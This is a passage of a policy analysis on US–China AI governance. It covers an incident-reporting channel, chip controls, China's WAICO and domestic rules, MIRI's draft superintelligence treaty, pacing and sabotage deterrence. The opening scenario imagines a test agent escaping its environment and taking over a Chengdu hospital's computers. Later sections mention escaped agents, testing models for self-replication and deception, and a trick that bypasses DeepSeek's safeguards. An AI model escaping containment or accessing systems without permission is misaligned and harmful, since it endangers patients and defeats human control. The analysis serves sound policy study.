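Suppose a company in San Francisco is testing an agent's ability to find weaknesses in computer networks. At 8 p.m. on a Friday in January, the agent escapes from its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it is noon on Saturday. The agent installs a program to run its own work on the hospital's computers, and the system that stores medical scans stops responding.

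At 11 p.m. the company's engineers notice unexplained traffic to a Chinese address and halt the agent, but the program it left in Chengdu keeps running. Companies have one hour to report, so the engineers inform the American office by midnight. The duty officer does not know whether anyone has been hurt, but she doesn't need to find out before acting, because the agreed threshold is unauthorised access.

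At 1 a.m. she sends the Chinese office a notice with the hospital's network address, the time of entry, the name of the program and the command that stops it. She leaves out the agent's design and the flaw it used to get in. Her Chinese counterpart checks the code that identifies the sender, acknowledges the message within 15 minutes and gets the instructions to the hospital by 2 a.m. San Francisco time (6 p.m. in Chengdu), three hours after the discovery.

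The channel could easily be much slower. If the company had 24 hours to report, American agencies then took 12 hours to agree on who could speak to Beijing, and the Chinese office was closed until nine o'clock on Monday morning, nobody in China would read the notice until 42 hours after the discovery.

Even a prompt notice might not convince Beijing that the intrusion was an accident. Chinese officials could suspect that an American intelligence agency had attacked the hospital and was using the company as cover. The command would be some evidence of good faith if it worked, and the company could later offer records of the test. American officials would have similar suspicions if a Chinese agent had entered a hospital in Ohio.

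A government must also want to send the notice. Let *A* be the cost of admitting the incident, *C* the cost of being caught after keeping quiet, and *p* the chance that the victim traces the intrusion without help. A government that considers only its own interests sends the notice when

*pC* > *A*

Suppose admitting an intrusion does the government 10 units of harm (*A*) and being caught does it 40. It then sends the notice only if the chance of discovery is above 25%, so it would stay silent about the intrusions that are hardest to trace, where the victim most needs a warning. An agreement that a notice is not an admission of legal liability, and that the recipient will keep it confidential, would reduce *A*. If *A* fell to 4, the government would send a notice whenever the chance of discovery was above 10%.

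### Chips, copying and regulation

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule also covers chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. The article also reports that the department run by Bessent, who leads the talks on shared risks, helped to draft the curbs.

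The two governments have mostly kept their conflict over export controls out of the AI dialogue. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said in September that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. MacCarthy and Schonander favour this separation, and would also leave out policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. The separation lets officials work on an alert system without first settling who may buy which chips. But Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so the AI talks leave out one of the things Beijing most wants from Washington.

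American officials and developers also accuse Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The Chinese government calls the accusation groundless and has promised to retaliate if the US government acts against Chinese AI companies. The dispute makes it harder to exchange testing methods, because an American company that explained in detail how it tests a model might help a competitor copy the model or get around its safeguards. The company will therefore want to share general methods and withhold results.

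On 20 November Bessent went further and said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That is wrong, since OpenAI's models carried out the best-known AI intrusion of the year. If American officials expect the danger to come only from China, they may design the channel to receive reports of Chinese incidents and neglect the rules that would let them report American ones.

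Trump's hostility to regulation is a more direct obstacle. In Shenzhen, the same week he announced the joint guardrails, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two positions are partly compatible, because an arrangement between two governments is not global and would give the UN no authority. But an incident channel depends on companies reporting their accidents, and even a light legal duty to report is a form of regulation. The "moderate regulations" he mentioned to Fox News would have to include something like that duty.

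Trump has reasons to accept some rules. KJZZ reported that growing technology outages in the United States led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters in both parties showed in the midterm elections that they opposed the unchecked spread of data centres. He would also give up little by agreeing to the channel, because it would not slow any American company's research.

### How much the relationship allows

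Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow, though he thought dialogue could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Events that autumn give his caution some support. Washington tightened its chip rules between two summits that were meant to improve relations, and the details of the channel were as vague in mid-November as in September.

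Other specialists expect small steps to lead to larger ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls an exchange of views on risk "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson says even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts say the September summit's working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, also thinks early results can build trust, but in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), he suggests starting with farm trade because AI is so contentious.

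One piece of evidence supports the gradual approach. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the chip rule, and preparations for the 27 November session continued afterwards. In 2024, by contrast, Beijing suspended nuclear consultations because of American arms sales to Taiwan. But China had other reasons to keep talking, including the trade truce and the hope that Trump would restrain officials in his administration who want tighter controls.

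Sceptics and optimists both expect the talks to continue, so another friendly communiqué would not show which view is right. It would be more informative if the two governments named their offices, published a threshold and exchanged a test message. These steps would make McGuire's estimate look too low, but only slightly, because they are easy to take. A law or regulation in both countries requiring companies to report incidents would be better evidence, because each government would have accepted a burden at home to make the channel work.

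The strongest evidence for the optimists would be a real notice about an incident that the other side had not discovered and might never have traced. If the channel was confidential, outsiders might not learn of the notice for years. They would also struggle to tell whether silence meant that nothing had happened, that a government had hidden something, or that officials had dealt with an incident quietly.

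It will be easier to see whether the channel survives a quarrel. If China stopped attending the dialogue or answering test messages after another American chip rule, the AI channel would be following the pattern of the military ones. The dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a failure to extend the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, would be an early test.

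## China's own proposals for governing AI

Besides talking with Washington, China has been promoting its own rules and institutions for AI to the rest of the world. Since 2023 it has published a statement of principles and an action plan, and founded an international organisation based in Shanghai. China promises safe AI in all three, but most of the detail is about helping poorer countries get the technology.

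### From principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In it, China called for AI systems to be tested according to their level of risk, and for developers to keep AI under human control at all times. China also objected to the use of exclusive groups of countries and technological monopolies to hold back other countries' AI. This objection was plainly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its limits on chip sales to China the day before.

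Two weeks later China, the United States and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

The Chinese government released a 13-point action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Donald Trump published a plan for winning the AI race. The text, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits mankind". Most of the points concern matters such as data centres, energy, open-source software and technical standards. The point on safety proposes assessing and grading risks and sharing information about threats. It doesn't name a capability at which a developer would have to stop, or a way for other countries to check compliance.

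At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*).

### What WAICO can do

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and others signed within weeks, and the agreement had 38 signatories by November. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 or EU country was among the original 29.

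In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's first 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. By national population figures, the members have closer to 40% of the world's people, and more than two-fifths of those live in China.

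WAICO's council takes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. The council can also admit observers and set up working groups. According to SESEC, WAICO's three priorities are training and joint research to build up members' AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. The RCC, which links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, adds harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

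None of these tasks involves inspecting a developer, licensing a model or limiting its training. Reducing risks is one of the agreement's general aims, so the council could create a working group on loss of control or biological weapons. But at the first meeting of members, in Beijing in November, Iran was still proposing a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*.

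WAICO's membership also makes strict safety rules unlikely. China is the only member with developers close to the frontier. If the council voted to limit the training of very large models, the other 37 countries would give up almost nothing, while China would have to restrain its developers as American companies carried on. China therefore has no reason to propose such a limit in WAICO, however dangerous it thinks such models are.

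WAICO's legal status was still unsettled in late November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily (2026), and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) notes that China was the first founder to do so. Russia has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree, so it may have confused the two.

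China would also like rich countries to join WAICO. It invited the European Commission in October, according to Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site relaying a Brussels outlet. In November its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). Both already belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure chip and AI supply chains. The EU's binding AI law also may not be compatible with WAICO's approach, according to Ludovika, a Hungarian university publication.

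### Why access comes before safety

Most WAICO members have no frontier developer to regulate and are short of chips, electricity and engineers. China offers them a way to get the technology, while an organisation concerned only with safety would offer them restrictions on something they don't have. In July 2026 Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a Greek report. That is an average of fewer than 40 for each of the roughly 130 countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

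Free models may be worth more to them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. *Two Symphonies, One World*, from the newsletter foreignaffairsinfo, argues that a poor country choosing between an expensive American licence and a free Chinese model makes an economic decision before a political one. Once its ministries and universities have built software around the Chinese model, they have a reason to keep using it. WAICO's work on technical standards could strengthen that tie, though SESEC leaves open whether members will adopt China-led standards in practice.

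Beijing insists on the UN for the same reason, since each country has one vote in the General Assembly and developing countries have a large majority there. In July 2024 the assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. China had sponsored an American resolution on safe AI that March. China supports a central role for the UN, but it also founded WAICO, which operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

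The language of equal access also gives China an argument against export controls. WAICO's agreement calls for an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, and export controls discriminate by design, since they let a company sell a chip to one country but not another. Governments that sign the agreement have therefore accepted the premise of China's argument, and Iran's delegate made the same argument at the November meeting. Xi said in July that countries should not stretch the concept of national security to cover AI. His foreign ministry had used nearly the same words in February 2025, according to *Çin süni intellekt sahəsində əməkdaşlığın siyasiləşdirilməsinə qarşıdır*, from the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

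So far this support has not changed the controls. None of the main suppliers of the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines has joined. China's gains are mainly diplomatic. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by India's World, says that as Washington withdraws from setting international norms, Beijing hopes to win the Global South's support for its "state-centric governance vision". *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a turn from building infrastructure towards reshaping norms and institutions.

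The members also have interests of their own. Asia Times argues that countries used to following AI rules written by others have good reason to accept an invitation to help write them, even from Beijing, but should wait to see what comes of it. Briefly's *China is leading the world on AI governance* quotes an editorial in the journal *Nature* urging governments everywhere to join in.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

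In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies of its own by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together once a year. Neither body deals with military AI.

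When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, China voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote was 117 to two, with two abstentions, according to the Associated Press. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, although its 40 experts include two Americans, as well as two Chinese. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

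| Body | Participants | Powers | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Training, standards, cooperation projects | Founder and host | Invited, not a member |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly report, without recommendations | Voted for its members | Voted against its members |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies and researchers | Discussion and a summary | Supports it | Rejects UN governance of AI |

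Kratsios's objection is hard to reconcile with the limited powers of the panel and the dialogue. The panel's experts are not allowed to tell governments what policy to adopt. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027, and provided for the chairs to summarise each discussion. The Geneva meeting could therefore produce at most a record of views, with no obligations for Washington or Beijing. China's support is also weak evidence that it wants restraint, since that support committed it to nothing. The panel could still help both governments by giving their negotiators an assessment of the risks that neither side had written.

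### Loss of control and misuse in Chinese policy

Senior Chinese officials have for several years talked about severe risks from AI. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence without reliable brakes. Li Qiang called for human control of AI when he proposed WAICO, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu warned the Security Council that terrorists and criminal networks might exploit AI, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*.

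In its November 2025 white paper on arms control, China's government treats AI as a new field of international security, alongside outer space and cyberspace. The passage is mostly about military uses of AI and has little bearing on a civilian model that escapes its developer's control. It repeats China's position that weapons should stay under human control and that countries should not use AI to seek absolute military advantage.

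Domestic policy is better evidence, because rules at home gain China little support abroad. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on it since August 2023. If a service could influence public opinion, its developer must submit a security assessment and register the algorithm. The authorities removed more than 3,500 AI products in an enforcement campaign in 2025.

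However, much of this system was built to control what people read. The national standard for generative AI lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers sample at least 1,000 of a model's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable, so a model could pass with 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000. That failure rate may be tolerable for insults or false advertising, but a single correct answer about making a pathogen more infectious could lead to disaster.

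In September 2025, the standards committee that works with China's internet regulator came closer to addressing frontier risks in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists the dangers that AI could escape human control and that it could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also notes that criminals can misuse open-source models. The framework is voluntary. The government has also added AI to its national emergency plan, which commits officials to prepare for incidents but does not require companies to prevent them.

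The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk management framework in July 2025 with "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested Chinese and American models for abilities such as self-replication, deception and help with biological weapons. It found that some models had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red line. Chinese scientists had already endorsed similar red lines in unofficial talks with Western colleagues.

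Companies have been slower to adopt such practices. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In December 2025 it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI smarter than people. The index rewards published policies, and the institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that Chinese companies are less in the habit of publishing them and face more state regulation, so the grades may understate what Chinese companies do on safety.

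Testing how models behave avoids that problem. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre belongs to a rival government and DeepSeek has since released newer models, but the gap is too large to be explained by differences in corporate culture.

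### The charge of fear-mongering

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Two days later Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his remark as an answer to the calls for a slowdown and does not mention the rest of the essay.

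Amodei had also urged Washington to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Guo was replying to a question about the essay, and the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". His remark is therefore weak evidence that Beijing dismisses the dangers of AI. It is better evidence that China will not discuss a slowdown on terms that keep it behind. (Trump rejected the calls on the same day, partly because he thought a slowdown could let China overtake the United States.)

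A freeze on nuclear warheads would pose the same difficulty. Suppose Chinese models are six and a half months behind and both countries normally improve at the same speed. If both halve their speed, China will take 13 months to reach today's American level, and the Americans will still be ahead then. If only the Americans halve theirs, China will catch up in 13 months, provided it can keep up its pace without newer American models to learn from. A joint slowdown combined with chip controls would be worst for Beijing, because China would give up speed and still lack the hardware to compete later.

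Amodei wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. Beijing has not published a counter-offer, such as a slowdown in exchange for chips. When Chinese officials describe AI as a threat, they often mean American AI. On the Sunday between Amodei's essay and Guo's reply, a senior Chinese security official published an article about AI's dangers, in which he accused "certain nations" of using their advantage to hinder other countries' innovation.

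### Open-weight models

China's support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with fear of misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a user or withdraw the model after discovering a danger. Once it has published the parameters, it cannot control the copies, and a user with modest equipment can retrain one to remove its safeguards. Chinese regulators can punish a company that offers a harmful service in China, but they cannot stop people from running copies abroad.

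Open release also has benefits. Independent researchers can examine an open model closely, and poorer countries can use it without depending on a foreign company. Open models can also help defenders, as one did for Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether the benefits exceed the risks depends on what the model can do, so a government could consistently support open release for most models and forbid it for the few that would help someone make a biological weapon. China's framework recognises the danger of misuse but does not make this distinction between models.

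### Restraint, influence or both

Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, argued in *Time* magazine in 2025 that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States should do the same. On this reading, Beijing wants restraint on dangers that threaten everyone, which explains its signing of the Bletchley Declaration, its domestic rules and the work of its state laboratories. But the reading does not explain why WAICO has no programme on severe risks, although China wrote the proposal and could have included one, or why the government promotes open models without limiting their dangerous capabilities. It also fits poorly with China's refusal to endorse the last two REAIM declarations on military AI, even though both were voluntary.

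Others think that China uses governance to gain influence and catch up. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, takes this view and presents a statement by G20 ministers on innovation as the start of an American answer. This view explains WAICO, the training places, the free models and the constant objections to export controls well, but it explains China's domestic governance poorly. Security assessments delay Chinese companies' products, and few foreign governments would notice if a standards committee left loss of control off its list.

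Guo's statement fits neither reading well. If the Chinese government wanted restraint above all, it might have welcomed Amodei's warning and rejected only the part about chips. If it wanted above all to catch up, it should have been pleased that the head of a leading American laboratory was calling for his industry to slow down.

The evidence best fits a government that treats severe risks as real but expects its own regulators to manage them, while using international bodies to improve its position. Such a government would share warnings and compare testing methods, which require it to give up little. Beijing would then agree to slow down only if its rival also gave something up, and WAICO cannot arrange that exchange because the United States is not a member.

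## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, and the alternatives to it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would both stop developing superintelligence, the kind of exchange that WAICO cannot arrange. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full treaty in 15 articles. The treaty would halt development everywhere until researchers could make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the same limits.

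The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so superhuman that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to control such a system, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping development. A government that puts the chance far lower has little reason to accept the treaty's burdens. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government is ready to sign the draft, and describe its numbers as best guesses.

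### Limits on training, chips and research

The main limits apply to the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Developers could train freely up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to show their code and data to the treaty's technical body and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The treaty would ban larger training runs, as well as the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to retrain an existing model.

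These limits are well below what leading developers already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵. People could keep using both models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

Within 120 days, each country would also have to place every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored sites. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic speed, they need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster just under the limit could carry out a banned training run, but only very slowly.

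Limits on computing power would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. It does not restrict applied work such as medical diagnosis. Governments would penalise forbidden research, and American and Chinese officials would interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations.

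Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might go unnoticed. Work on a new algorithm is harder to detect than a data centre because it needs no building or power line that a satellite could photograph.

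### Two founders with vetoes

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and it could act only by consensus. This rule is the draft's weakest point, because each country could veto an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. If the United States suspected a secret data centre in Sichuan, it could ask for a short-notice inspection, but China would have to open the site within 24 hours only if the council, including China, had agreed. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it takes three-quarters of the council to stop an inspection. In place of such inspections, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members would have to offer asylum.

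Other countries could join, but they would have no vote unless the founders added them to the council. The council could amend the treaty by itself. In return for joining, members could own large clusters and buy advanced chips, which the treaty would generally deny to outsiders.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to disable or hand over all its large computing clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. New START let a party leave on three months' notice and keep its arsenal. It is hard to imagine the United States giving up the computers its largest companies depend on to leave a treaty, so in practice a founding member would either stay or break the rules.

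A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, or in an emergency, any member could take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The member would not need the council's permission, but the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had ended and annex no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

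Countries that never signed could also be attacked under these rules. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a national chatbot on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 might therefore become a target, although the draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals. That description fits better than "arms control" because the members would promise to act together against outsiders as well as to restrain themselves.

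### What Washington and Beijing would exchange

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". China could object that it preserves that lead. Both views are partly right, because American companies would keep the best existing models and far more computing power to run them on, but could not use these advantages to build anything much better. China would no longer have to fear that they might.

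The freeze on chips would probably last longer than the one on models. China's chipmakers are behind those of Taiwan and South Korea, and the treaty would restrict research into better AI chips and how to make them. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, so the United States could permanently deny China the best ones. China could do the same to the United States, because the rule also covers sales among America's allies. For example, China could stop a Dutch company from supplying a new factory in Arizona.

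China would gain equal standing with the United States and possibly more chips. Under the treaty, chip sales between members would be approved by default. The United States would not have to lift its export controls, but the case for them would be weaker because inspectors would monitor how Chinese buyers used the chips. In return, China would have to admit American inspectors to data centres that it may regard as strategic. The draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, which would make it easier for both militaries to accept, but either could hide a project there.

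AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deal that addresses Beijing's objection to staying behind. In this scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public, and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. China would have much less to object to, but Washington would have to give up its lead, and the published research would help anyone running a secret project.

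Other countries could obstruct the treaty even without a vote. Russia has little advanced computing, but it could host other people's chips. It could also veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and its nuclear weapons make a strike on a Russian data centre very dangerous. The chip-making states have more power to obstruct the treaty. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. If either refused inspectors, the founders could not track new chips from the factory. The treaty would also restrict the research these companies depend on.

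Taiwan is a further problem because Beijing does not accept it as a state that could sign. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear plants as a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them under an arrangement with the United States. Taiwan might still refuse to let Chinese officials into its chip factories.

MIRI argues that a coalition controlling chips, factories and cloud services can succeed without universal membership. A country with large data centres could refuse to declare them, but AI chips last only a few years and members would not sell it replacements. This argument is convincing only for countries that buy their chips, because a country that makes its own could replace them.

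### Why the limits would have to fall

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to about a third each year. To keep banning the same level of ability, the limit after *t* years would have to be

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ FLOP

After about four years this would be 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a week. To keep undeclared clusters as harmless as before, the treaty would also have to lower the registration limit from 16 H100s to one within two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers. If the research ban cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.5, it would take about 11 years to reach 10²² FLOP, and the limit would have to be down to one H100 after about seven. The ban would have to work very well to last for decades. In December 2025, MIRI published an analysis suggesting that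 this kind of progress may be much faster than many people had expected.

The draft sets its limit low partly to leave a buffer against progress of this kind, some of which was expected before a treaty took effect. Its figures date from August 2025. On the same trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 could achieve what would have taken more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025, so 16 months of delay would already have used up part of the buffer.

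Open-weight models make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. The treaty would limit large-scale retraining, but anyone with a copy could still make small changes, and better methods would make those changes more effective. Every powerful model that a company publishes before a treaty takes effect gives a future violator a better starting point. If the two governments signed in 2030 instead of 2027, they would probably need stricter limits to achieve the same result.

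The draft restricts training much more than the use of existing models. In August 2025 its authors judged that existing models could not do enough AI research to bring superintelligence much closer. If a model could do that much, inspectors would have to monitor what people used it for, which is far more intrusive than checking whether a data centre is training a new model. Developers are trying to build such models. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

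MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once. In its summary, it suggests that they start with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then add secure channels between officials and notice of large training runs, and negotiate limits only later. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 resembles one of these early steps.

### Pacing

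In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei calls for much less. As the Indian news agency ANI summarised it, he wants outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and eventually global cooperation. According to MIRI, more than a thousand AI company employees joined the calls for a possible slowdown.

Under pacing, American companies would keep building more capable models, but more slowly, so that safety testing could keep up. They could start without a treaty, foreign inspectors or a ban on research, and China would give up nothing at first. But Amodei also wants "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. His plan therefore preserves the American lead more openly than MIRI's does, and China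 predictably rejected a slowdown on those terms.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assumes that China will never accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good. It therefore proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development, then drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both countries. Amodei would keep the chip controls during a slowdown, whereas this approach would bargain with such pressure. Washington has kept its chip controls out of the AI dialogue, so it has not made that offer.

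Pacing is also hard to define. A company could halve its training compute, release half as many models or slow its work until its test scores rose half as fast, and each rule would have different effects. An American company that thought its rivals were cheating could speed up again. Competitors that agreed on a common speed might break US antitrust law unless Congress or regulators gave them permission. Pacing would also need help from the government of Donald Trump, who dismissed the warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy".

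### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) relies on threats instead of agreed limits. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project because they would fear domination or a disaster. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

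Under a system of deterrence by threat of sabotage, no country would have to sign anything or admit inspectors. The threat would not make the American lead permanent, because it would stop the United States from using that lead to reach superintelligence. The United States would have more to lose than China, because it has more data centres to attack. Countries that could not sabotage a superpower's project would have no say.

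The main difficulty is knowing when to act. Satellites detect a missile launch within minutes, but a breakthrough in training may leave no outward sign. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). If a government cannot see how close its rival is to superintelligence, it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat would need clearer and earlier red lines.

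Accidents like the intrusion at Hugging Face are another danger. If escaped American AI agents damaged a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government might mistake the damage for sabotage and retaliate before anyone in the US government knew what had happened.

MIRI's treaty also ultimately depends on sabotage and military force, but it would first set limits that both sides could try to measure, so a government would know which actions might provoke an attack. AI 2040 goes further and has countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction". Scher and colleagues mention a less violent version, in which each of the two powers could permanently shut down the other's chips remotely.

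### Coalitions that start without China

The United States and its allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, so they could begin without China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies keep chips from its adversaries and build powerful AI first, then share the benefits with countries that supported it. The members would race first, and any restraint would come later. If they held back from the start, they would have little time, since Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

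A coalition of middle powers could put pressure on both the United States and China. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes a coalition that would restrict trade with any country that pursues superintelligence, including the superpowers. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory chips that American AI needs. In theory they could refuse to sell to either country until both accepted limits, but Washington could retaliate quickly, because Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection and the best machines from the Dutch company ASML contain American parts.

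Although neither coalition would need China's consent, they would give it no reason to stop. China might join later if the terms suited it, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. But that treaty recognised China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, and an AI coalition designed to keep China behind would offer it no comparable status.

### When mutual restraint would hold

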